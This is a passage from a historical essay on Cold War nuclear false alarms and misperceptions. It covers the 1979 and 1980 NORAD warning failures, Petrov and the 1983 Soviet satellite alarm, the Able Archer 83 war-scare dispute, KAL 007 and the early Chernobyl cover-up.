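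Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need to reply to Brezhnev. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside this argument, but the drafting continued. In an internal State Department memo from 1979, Shulman said that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. He thought it unwise to assume that Moscow had hidden motives, and suggested that Americans would worry too if they heard that a similar Soviet alarm had sent up a dozen planes. He called the draft reply "kindergarten stuff" and "gratuitously snotty". His own version, which would have given away no secrets, said that Brezhnev's concern was understandable, that press accounts were incomplete and therefore misleading, and that the incident had shown that the safeguards worked.

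The United States informed its allies before it answered the Soviet Union. The Pentagon gave the Dutch government the main facts on 14 November, because ministers in The Hague expected a question in parliament. Two weeks later the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable named after the planned "theater nuclear forces", supplied talking points for the rest of NATO. It told diplomats to stress that human judgment could override a malfunction. It also said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but according to Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, there had been no earlier alert. American officials were still getting details wrong 19 days after the event, in a message for allies that several departments had checked.

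The United States replied to Moscow on 4 December, three weeks after the protest. Brezhnev had written to the president, but a mid-level State Department official delivered the reply to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The National Security Archive found that Vance had approved this version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter, though he reportedly disliked it. The Soviets answered that they had not been looking for an argument and that their concern was "profound and natural".

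Odom may have been right about the propaganda, and Brezhnev may also have been worried. A reply explaining the fault would have addressed any real concern and left the Soviets less to exploit. The 1971 agreement did little to help. It required notice when warning systems detected unidentified objects, but on 9 November the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the missiles appeared only on screens. The United States could have informed Moscow voluntarily. Instead, Brezhnev had to rely on press reports, which were wrong about the cause and possibly about who had been told.

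### The faulty component of June 1980

Less than seven months later, NORAD's computers produced another series of false warnings. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup post in Maryland showed 9,000. Officers took no action, but NORAD began to look for the cause. On 3 June the fault returned in the middle of the night. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the event from declassified papers. The times below are Washington time and differ slightly between documents.

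| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
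| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference ends |

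At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, confirms that no sensor detected anything. Hart and Goldwater give two other reasons why officers soon disbelieved the warning. The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon called the more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. The senators heard that the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous because the conference also triggered new military steps. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off in response and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft near Washington taxied into position but did not take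 off.

Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their computers were sending out. Brown later told Carter that technicians could not make the chip fail again.

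NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some SAC crews started their engines again, while the president's command aircraft stayed where it was. NORAD formally declared within four minutes that there was no attack, and SAC ended its alert 13 minutes later.

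The Pentagon made useful changes. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for routine checks. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending crews to the bombers. NORAD had wanted a separate test computer before November 1979, and it began operating in September 1980. Officials approved it in under two months, though approval normally took a year or more.

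The press soon reported the June alarms as well. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie told him that human judgment would prevent a false signal from causing a war. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers could see the American bombers preparing and raise their own alert in response. An unnamed defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

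### The Oko satellites and the alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's new warning system, Oko, entered full service in December 1982 and used satellites in elongated orbits to watch American missile fields. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the satellite's view. Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe and saw Montana at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's visible disc. Soviet designers chose this angle so that infrared light from the ground would have to cross a great deal of air, which absorbed most of it and made sunlit land and low clouds look dim. The exhaust of a rocket climbing above that air would still look bright.

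This arrangement did not work for high clouds, because there was much less air between them and the satellite to block the sunlight they reflected. The date was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the missile field and the satellite were almost in line. Sunlight struck the clouds at a shallow angle and reflected towards the satellite as if from a mirror, instead of scattering in all directions. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

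Forden and colleagues call this a guess because they had no photographs of the clouds. But the following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. This fits their explanation, since light would reach that satellite at a different angle and the same clouds could not dazzle both satellites at once. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a Soviet commission also found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

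The officer in charge that night was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software specialist who worked on the system's algorithms and took regular shifts at its command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the satellite's picture, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

In later accounts he gave several reasons. An attack without warning seemed unlikely even in a tense autumn, a few weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and a few weeks before the Able Archer exercise. He had been trained to expect a massive American strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and not fully reliable. The argument from the small number of missiles was good, but it would not have helped identify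 the 1979 false alarm, in which test data imitated a massive strike. It also depended on what Soviet planners assumed about American strategy.

### What ground radar could add

Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) mentions another reason: Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack. That evidence was much weaker at the start than later, because radar could detect the missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, as Physics Today also notes. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, while the satellites might have given 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would therefore have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. Russia Matters says Petrov had 10 minutes to decide.

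The earlier example of the two warning sensors shows how much this matters. In the crisis, silence from the second sensor cut the chance of an attack from 91% to about 9%. That sensor would miss about 10 of the 990 real attacks and stay silent in nearly all of the 99 false alarms, so the chance is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 98.9) ≈ 9%.

The result depends heavily on how many attacks the second sensor misses:

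| Share of attacks the second sensor misses | Chance of an attack if it stays silent |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 9% |
| 10% | about 50% |
| 50% | about 83% |
| 100%, because the missiles are still below the horizon | about 91% |

In the last row, a radar that detects nothing provides no information, so an officer would be wrong to take comfort from it. The Americans had better evidence in 1979 because their satellites could detect missiles almost as soon as they left the ground. If the satellites detected nothing, that was strong evidence against an attack within the first minutes. A 9% chance of nuclear attack is still alarming, but it strongly favors waiting for more data.

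### How close the Soviet alarm came to a launch

The popular account credits Petrov alone with preventing a computer error from starting a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes how he had a "gut feeling" that something was wrong and reported a false alarm despite protocol and pressure, which may have prevented an all-out war.

Podvig agrees that Petrov judged the alarm correctly but thinks the danger has been exaggerated. The computer seems to have sent the warning automatically up the chain of command to the General Staff in Moscow, and Petrov could not have stopped it. He added an assessment, but officers at the command posts of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff could all make their own. They were used to false alarms and knew the system was unreliable.

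Podvig also argues that under Soviet procedures a warning alone could not have led to a launch. In peacetime the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication lines for that order. It would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to rely on weapons that would survive an attack. In the early 1980s it was preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress, but a launch of that kind also required explosions first.

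This account is better supported than the popular one, but the evidence is far from complete. Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any Soviet documents on accidents are available. He also says that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. The rules describe what leaders intended to do, but nobody knows what they would have done if the radars had also reported an attack. Even a preliminary command would have been risky, since it would have brought the forces closer to a launch in a tense year. Podvig appears to have become less alarmed about the incident over time, since he, Forden and Postol called it "all but disastrous" in a 2000 article.

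The alarm remained secret until Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, disclosed it in the early 1990s. Russia Matters reports that Votintsev praised Petrov immediately afterwards. Investigators then pressed Petrov about why he had not written down the details as they happened, and he received no official recognition. Petrov believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat for a system the authorities had rushed into service. He told an interviewer in 2004 that if he had been rewarded, "someone would have had to take the rap", probably the influential scientists who had designed the system.

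This secrecy also meant that in 1983 Washington could not deny the attack or explain anything, because it did not know that it was suspected of launching one. In 1979 the Soviet Union at least knew that something had gone wrong and could protest.

### Accidents, blame and learning

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. If the system is also "tightly coupled", one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to understand a failure before it spreads. Safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can fail. In June 1980, for example, the faulty warnings travelled in messages that NORAD had introduced to check its communication lines.

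Sagan applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and added that officials prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator, because admitting a design fault would be more embarrassing and more expensive. According to the National Security Archive, he complained that defence officials had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof. Secrecy makes this worse, because people cannot learn from accidents they don't know about.

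A lot of evidence supports this second argument. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD's equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East switched his computer to training mode to impress a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the computer sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. NORAD made almost the same mistake 22 months later, when simulated data got into a live system, but the Americans had had no chance to learn from the Soviet incident.

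Defenders of the system point out that the safeguards held every time. Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors" before they can spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had recognised the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, which protected the aircraft without sending them to attack. On the Soviet side, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent an alert order to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and officers at all but one recognised the mistake.

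The defenders have the stronger argument about those particular nights. People noticed that the sensor data did not match the screens, and no one prepared to launch a missile. But the conditions were favourable. None of the alarms happened during a direct military confrontation, when officers would have had more reason to believe a warning. Sagan also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The Soviet submarine launches of March 1980 took place only 11 weeks before the chip failed. If it had failed on the day of those launches, the satellites and radars would have detected real missiles, and officers would have needed more time to work out that most of the missiles on their screens did not exist.

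Officials learned something between the two American alarms. NORAD sent up no fighters in June 1980, and by July Brown had stopped promising that false alarms would not happen again. He warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another one, and that they would have to rely on people to catch it.

Podvig doubts that people are such a reliable safeguard. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, he observes that the officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists covered how to respond to a warning, but not what to do about a machine they no longer trusted. On 6 June, SAC sounded the alert again even though the officers already knew that NORAD's computer was producing false warnings. Podvig asks readers to imagine an AI system's assessment in place of the numbers. The officers could telephone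 NORAD, but that would not help much if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

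## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over how dangerous it was

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet air units in Central Europe went on alert at the same time. No sensor failed and there was no accident. If Soviet officers suspected an attack, they were misreading a routine exercise, and the United States did not know they were. Some historians think the exercise brought the two sides close to nuclear war. Others deny that it caused a war scare, a period when one side's leaders or forces fear that the other is about to attack.

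### New missiles in Europe

The Soviet Union had spent several years deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying two American weapons from late 1983, the Pershing II ballistic missile and a slower cruise missile. The United States said the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. According to *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, a National Security Archive document collection (2018), Soviet specialists estimated 2,500 kilometres, which would be enough. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov told his Warsaw Pact colleagues in October 1983 that the missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order a reply.

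Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, told a West German visitor that a Pershing II missile would take about six minutes to arrive. He also worried about accidents, saying that the person at the button might be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". Soviet commanders of his generation remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941. With six minutes of warning, they could hardly rely on satellites and radars alone, so they also wanted spies to detect an attack while the enemy was still preparing it.

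### RYaN and its warning signs

Andropov had given the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, this task in 1981, when he was its chairman. He told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in Western countries a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where governments would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Some of these subjects required reports at least every two weeks.

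Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), describes a later, longer list of warning signs. It included full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Preparations for nuclear war might produce all of these signs, but most of them also occur for ordinary reasons. In late October 1983, two changes matched what KGB officers were looking for. American bases tightened security because a bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and coded messages between Washington and London increased because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony.

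Such signs are weak evidence of war, as some invented figures show. Suppose that blood drives are twice as common in the weeks before a war as in other weeks. Seeing one would then double the odds of war, raising the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Ten independent signs of this strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 1%. But if a single bombing or exercise causes all ten, they are little more evidence than one sign, and a report that counts them separately overstates the chance of war by a factor of about 500.

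Many of the people who collected the signs did not believe in them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they were sceptical of it. Each officer had reason to comply, because nobody would punish him for reporting a full car park, but he could expect trouble for leaving out a sign that later proved important. Headquarters received the reports without the doubts, and its own worry led it to ask for more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that reviewed the affair in 1990, called this a "self-reinforcing cycle".

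Miles argues that RYaN was too undeveloped to alarm anyone in 1983. Its planners wanted a computer system that could weigh masses of intelligence at once, and they gave the work to a KGB research institute. They did not finish the list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German officials that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought RYaN was a waste of time. But Kryuchkov also told the East Germans that month that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. Soviet leaders therefore probably did not receive a computer-generated warning of an attack, but anxious reports were reaching Moscow.

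### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air defence forces in the region were already nervous. That spring, American navy aircraft had flown a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. The State Department rejected the Soviet protest because it did not recognise the island as Soviet, although a Pentagon planning office admitted that the aircraft had probably flown over the area. Andropov had then ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders.

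An American reconnaissance aircraft had also been near the airliner's route that night, waiting for a Soviet missile test. A later National Security Agency history found "no question" that Soviet controllers thought they were tracking another spy plane. The Reagan administration saw the shooting as the deliberate killing of civilians. It insisted at the time that the controllers could not have confused the two types of aircraft, and it left the reconnaissance flight out of its first public account.

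Moscow at first denied shooting the plane down. The news agency TASS reported that an intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, and the government admitted the shootdown only on 6 September. Andropov then blamed the United States for a "sophisticated provocation" using a South Korean airliner. In private, Kryuchkov told the East German security minister that Soviet forces would not have fired if they had known it was a passenger plane. Soviet divers found the flight recorders that autumn, but Moscow kept this secret, and Russia handed over the tapes only in January 1993. The tapes supported the explanation that the crew had made a navigation error.

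Each government thus treated the other's mistake as deliberate. Kryuchkov's explanation would have been embarrassing, but it was more believable than the public one and much closer to the truth. After the denial, Americans had little reason to believe anything Moscow said about its fears, which affected how they interpreted the Soviet alert two months later.

### The exercise day by day

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of NATO exercises. In Reforger, one of the largest, the United States flew about 16,000 soldiers to Europe, and 27 observers watched under the Helsinki agreement of 1975. That agreement contained confidence-building measures, steps such as notice and observation that make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. The measures applied to large troop manoeuvres, so they did not cover Able Archer, which took place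 in headquarters and moved no combat troops.

In the exercise's script, "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, invaded several countries and fought "Blue", which was NATO. Nate Jones, who spent more than a decade at the National Security Archive obtaining records of the exercise, published a summary of each day's moves, written by NATO's military headquarters, in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013). Accounts of events on the Soviet side come mostly from American intelligence.

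| Date | NATO exercise | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | | Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on heightened alert in the evening |
| 4 November | In the script, Orange attacks and Blue declares a general alert | Air forces suspend all flights except intelligence flights, until 10 November |
| 5 November | | KGB headquarters sends London a list of signs to watch for |
| 6 November | In the script, Orange uses chemical weapons | |
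| 7 November | The exercise begins, and NATO's commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons | Holiday for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution |
| 8 November | The commander asks to use a few nuclear weapons on fixed targets, and gets approval in the evening | KGB headquarters reports an alert at American bases on this day or the next, according to Gordievsky |
| 9 November | NATO simulates the strikes in the morning, and the commander later asks for more | The alert ends, according to Miles |
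| 10 November | Political authorities approve the second request | |
| 11 November | NATO simulates the second strikes and ends the exercise | |

The Soviet alert began five days before the exercise did. A British intelligence report, which dated the exercise 2 to 11 November, may explain the gap. In earlier years the exercise had started with NATO forces already at general alert on paper. In 1983 staff first sent messages that moved them step by step from normal readiness to general alert, so anyone listening in would have heard what seemed to be an alliance preparing for war.

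NATO had also changed the procedures and message formats for using nuclear weapons. Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters, some of them in gas masks, and several times referred to B-52 flights as "strikes". An American air force report called these slips a "sensitive, political issue", because the bombers were supposed to have only a conventional role. But according to NATO's summary, the nuclear part of the exercise was smaller than in previous years. Warsaw Pact intelligence also knew the exercise well. East German officers had an accurate outline of the script in advance, and wrote that the script did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation.

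Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that the White House had kept the president and other senior figures out of the exercise so that Moscow could see it was not real. Miles accepts this account, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not remember any such decision, and NATO's historian wrote that nobody had ever planned for national leaders to take part. If McFarlane did send this signal, there is no evidence that anyone in Moscow noticed it.

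### Soviet and Warsaw Pact reactions

A State Department appendix on the exercise describes the alert in East Germany. Commanders had to staff their posts around the clock and arm one squadron in every fighter-bomber regiment. If they all obeyed, at least 108 aircraft stood ready to take off within 30 minutes. One squadron asked to leave the jamming equipment off its aircraft because of an unexpected weight problem. American analysts suspected that the crews were loading real weapons they had never carried before.

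The Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, also went on alert, and the National Security Agency reported that the alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The advisory board called the military reaction "unparalleled in scale". It found that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during previous exercises.

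Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who helped direct the SS-20 force, recalled that his missiles also went on "combat alert" and that he received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, had spent the climax of the exercise in a protected command post. But Yesin said that his forces never got close to a launch, and that the tension was lower than in Cuba, where he had served in 1962.

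### Why Perroots advised against an alert

On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read a report on the alert in East Germany. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the alert was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to wait, because there was too little evidence to justify it.

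Perroots did not have all the relevant intelligence during the exercise. The report on the 4th Air Army and its nuclear preparations is dated 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended. American intelligence also took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. The alert began on a Wednesday night and was soon followed by a weekend and the 7 November holiday, so the lack of flights always seemed to have an ordinary explanation. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time what he learned afterwards.

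*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes the advisory board's description of the decision as "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The board thought Perroots and his colleagues had acted correctly by instinct, since nobody had told them what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean. Missing information helped to keep things calm here, but it could as easily have had the opposite effect if the alarming report had arrived first and the reassuring explanation three weeks later.

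Nobody can know what an American alert would have caused. Soviet observers would have seen real aircraft being armed during a nuclear exercise, which their superiors had told them to look for. They might have raised their own alert further or waited, as Perroots did. Two senior CIA officials wrote in 1989 that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". How much Perroots prevented depends on how frightened the Soviet commanders already were.

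### The case that the fear was real

The advisory board reexamined the affair because Perroots sent officials a memorandum about it when he retired in January 1989. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger."

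The cost and secrecy of the Soviet measures support this view. CIA director William Casey told Reagan in June 1984 that the measures were expensive, whereas bluster is supposed to cost the other side more than the blusterer. In the same period the Soviet army had stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow also grounded its aircraft so quietly that American intelligence missed it for a week, which would have been odd if it was pretending to be afraid in order to frighten Western voters.

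There is some Soviet evidence too. Eight days after the exercise, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell apart from a real deployment for an attack. That article could have been propaganda, but a confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984. Vitalii Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence department, remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" in which his office organised night shifts. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer, is often quoted as saying he had never heard of Able Archer. But he said in the same interview that Autumn Forge and Reforger were the most dangerous of NATO's exercises, so Soviet officers may have known Able Archer by another name.

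Soviet planning made such fears more dangerous. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in 1983 the Soviet military rehearsed a pre-emptive strike for the first time since the Second World War. In the exercise, the military acted on reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack. A force with such a plan could start a war by mistake if it trusted false information.

Jones makes a stronger claim than the board did, writing in *Countdown to declassification* (2013) that the Kremlin genuinely feared full-scale war might be imminent. The board admitted that the depth of Soviet military leaders' concern was "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive, which shares much of Jones's view, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

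### The case that leaders were not afraid

In the CIA's May 1984 estimate, Fritz Ermarth and other analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation". Moscow had put only selected air units on heightened readiness, and a government that expected nuclear war would have prepared much more. The analysts could explain each of the other measures by an ordinary military or political purpose. They thought the talk of war was meant to turn Western opinion against Reagan and the new missiles. Ermarth later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

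The advisory board objected that the analysts had explained away awkward facts and had never specified which defensive preparations they would expect to see. The analysts had conceded in the estimate that they had "inadequate information" about how the Soviets interpreted American exercises. The board acknowledged that its criticism relied on evidence not available in 1984.

Historians with access to Eastern European archives have since greatly strengthened the case that Able Archer did not alarm Soviet leaders. Miles finds that the Czechoslovak military intelligence report on Autumn Forge gave Able Archer barely more than a page and showed no alarm. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting the day after the shooting down of flight 007. Andropov was ill and ran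 the country from his sickbed, so he might have discussed a possible attack there, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to Andropov, said the matter never reached him.

Miles also points to the behaviour of the Soviet armed forces. By his account, the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear strikes and could best have hidden a real one. Officers in missile bunkers heard that the risk was higher because of the holiday, not because of the exercise. Gelii Batenin, a General Staff officer, said that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. In September, Petrov's superiors had immediately accepted his report that the satellite alarm was false, which would be strange if they constantly expected an attack.

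Gordievsky is the main source for the more frightening version. He remembered urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and gave the countdown to a first strike as one possible reason. No historian has found such a telegram, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not recall one. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, suggests that KGB stations passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misunderstood them. Akhromeyev called Gordievsky's stories "self-serving falsifications". But Akhromeyev had his own reasons to deny that the General Staff had panicked, and documents published since confirm much of what Gordievsky said about RYaN.

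Both sides cite Yesin. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. In the National Security Archive's fuller version, Yesin adds that "of course" they could not rule one out completely. The fuller version is probably the best description of the Soviet military's state of mind, although it comes from one man's memory more than 20 years later.

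Miles has the better argument about the political leadership. A government that thought nuclear war might begin within days would have left some trace in its meetings, its allies' files or its officials' memoirs. The evidence about the armed forces is more mixed. The Soviet air alert certainly happened, and it seems not to have been just for show, but commanders can arm aircraft as a precaution without believing that war is coming. The danger was how they might have reacted if something else had gone wrong, such as a satellite alarm or an American alert, and we can't infer much about that from the Politburo's calm.

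### The records published in November 2025

The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in an official history in 2021 and later withdrew the volume. According to Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, the volume reappeared in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer. The department said it had removed them because the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum. In November 2025 the National Security Archive published the missing pages.

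The pages include the CIA's reply to Perroots, in which two officials called the Soviet alert "a worrisome episode" and accepted that Washington had not warned commanders in Europe well enough. Their tone differed considerably from the CIA's in 1984, although they still described the exercise as routine.

One document not previously public, a CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected a nuclear war to begin, can support either side of the dispute. The analysts found that Soviet doctrine had a "strong bias for preemption", and that the Pershing II gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Podvig, by contrast, believes that Soviet procedures required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch. The CIA analysts wrote that they did not know how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war" and how far Soviet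 officials had created or used it for their own ends.

Better evidence probably exists, most of it in Moscow. The General Staff's orders for the alert would show who approved it, what reason they gave and when it ended. The 1983 alert would look routine if the same units had also armed their aircraft during Able Archer in 1981 and 1982. If they had not, the board's case would be much stronger. Storage records could confirm whether nuclear warheads moved, and the KGB's outgoing telegrams for 8 and 9 November would settle whether Gordievsky remembered them correctly. The British government has withheld most of its intelligence report *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*, which might show what the allies intercepted. Even a complete record of Soviet movements, however, would not reveal what the commanders believed.

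### Reagan and what Washington did not know

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. He and Secretary of State George Shultz were already discussing a private channel to Moscow. In June 1984 he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this with the Soviet leader face to face. When he read Casey's memorandum a few days later, he called the events "really scary".

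There is little evidence that Able Archer turned Reagan towards diplomacy. The diary entries do not mention the exercise. In October he had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed". McFarlane said in 1988 that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. McFarlane also remembered him treating the Soviet fears as either strange paranoia or a trick, and best ignored in both cases, but the diary entries are more sympathetic. Reports of Soviet fear probably strengthened an intention to negotiate that Reagan already had.

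The United States learned of the Soviet reaction slowly, and partly from its allies. No daily intelligence briefing for the president mentioned Able Archer or the Soviet alert during the exercise. British intelligence, drawing on Gordievsky, pressed the Americans to look into the matter in 1984, but the State Department suspected the British of wanting Reagan to soften his language. Jones shows in the last part of *The 1983 War Scare* that when the department then prepared a version of the CIA's estimate for NATO, officials removed every reference to Able Archer. The governments that had taken part in the exercise therefore did not learn from this version how Soviet forces had reacted, so it is unsurprising that NATO's historian later found that senior participants remembered no war scare.

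This ignorance matters whether or not Soviet leaders were afraid. Washington had too little information to judge, so it was lucky to be right if they were calm. If some of their commanders were frightened, American officers came close to arming aircraft in front of them without knowing they were afraid. On 14 November 1983, three days after Able Archer ended, the Pentagon and the CIA completed a joint assessment of the nuclear balance, in which they admitted that they did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was imminent. By March 1984 some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises, and the two governments agreed on new notification rules later in the decade.

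## 1986 to 2016: reporting accidents and computer failures

The Soviet Union had two serious nuclear accidents in 1986, before those new rules came into force. It said nothing about the first, at Chernobyl, until other countries noticed the fallout. The second was a fire on a missile submarine five months later, which it reported to Washington almost at once.

### Chernobyl and the early notification convention

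On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. Staff first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish monitors were also showing high readings, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they had no information about an accident. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS admitted the accident in a few sentences.

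The full Politburo first discussed the accident that same day, according to a transcript in RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet records, documents the cover-up and the revelation and shock that followed. Neighbouring countries lost two days in which they could have tested milk and kept children indoors.

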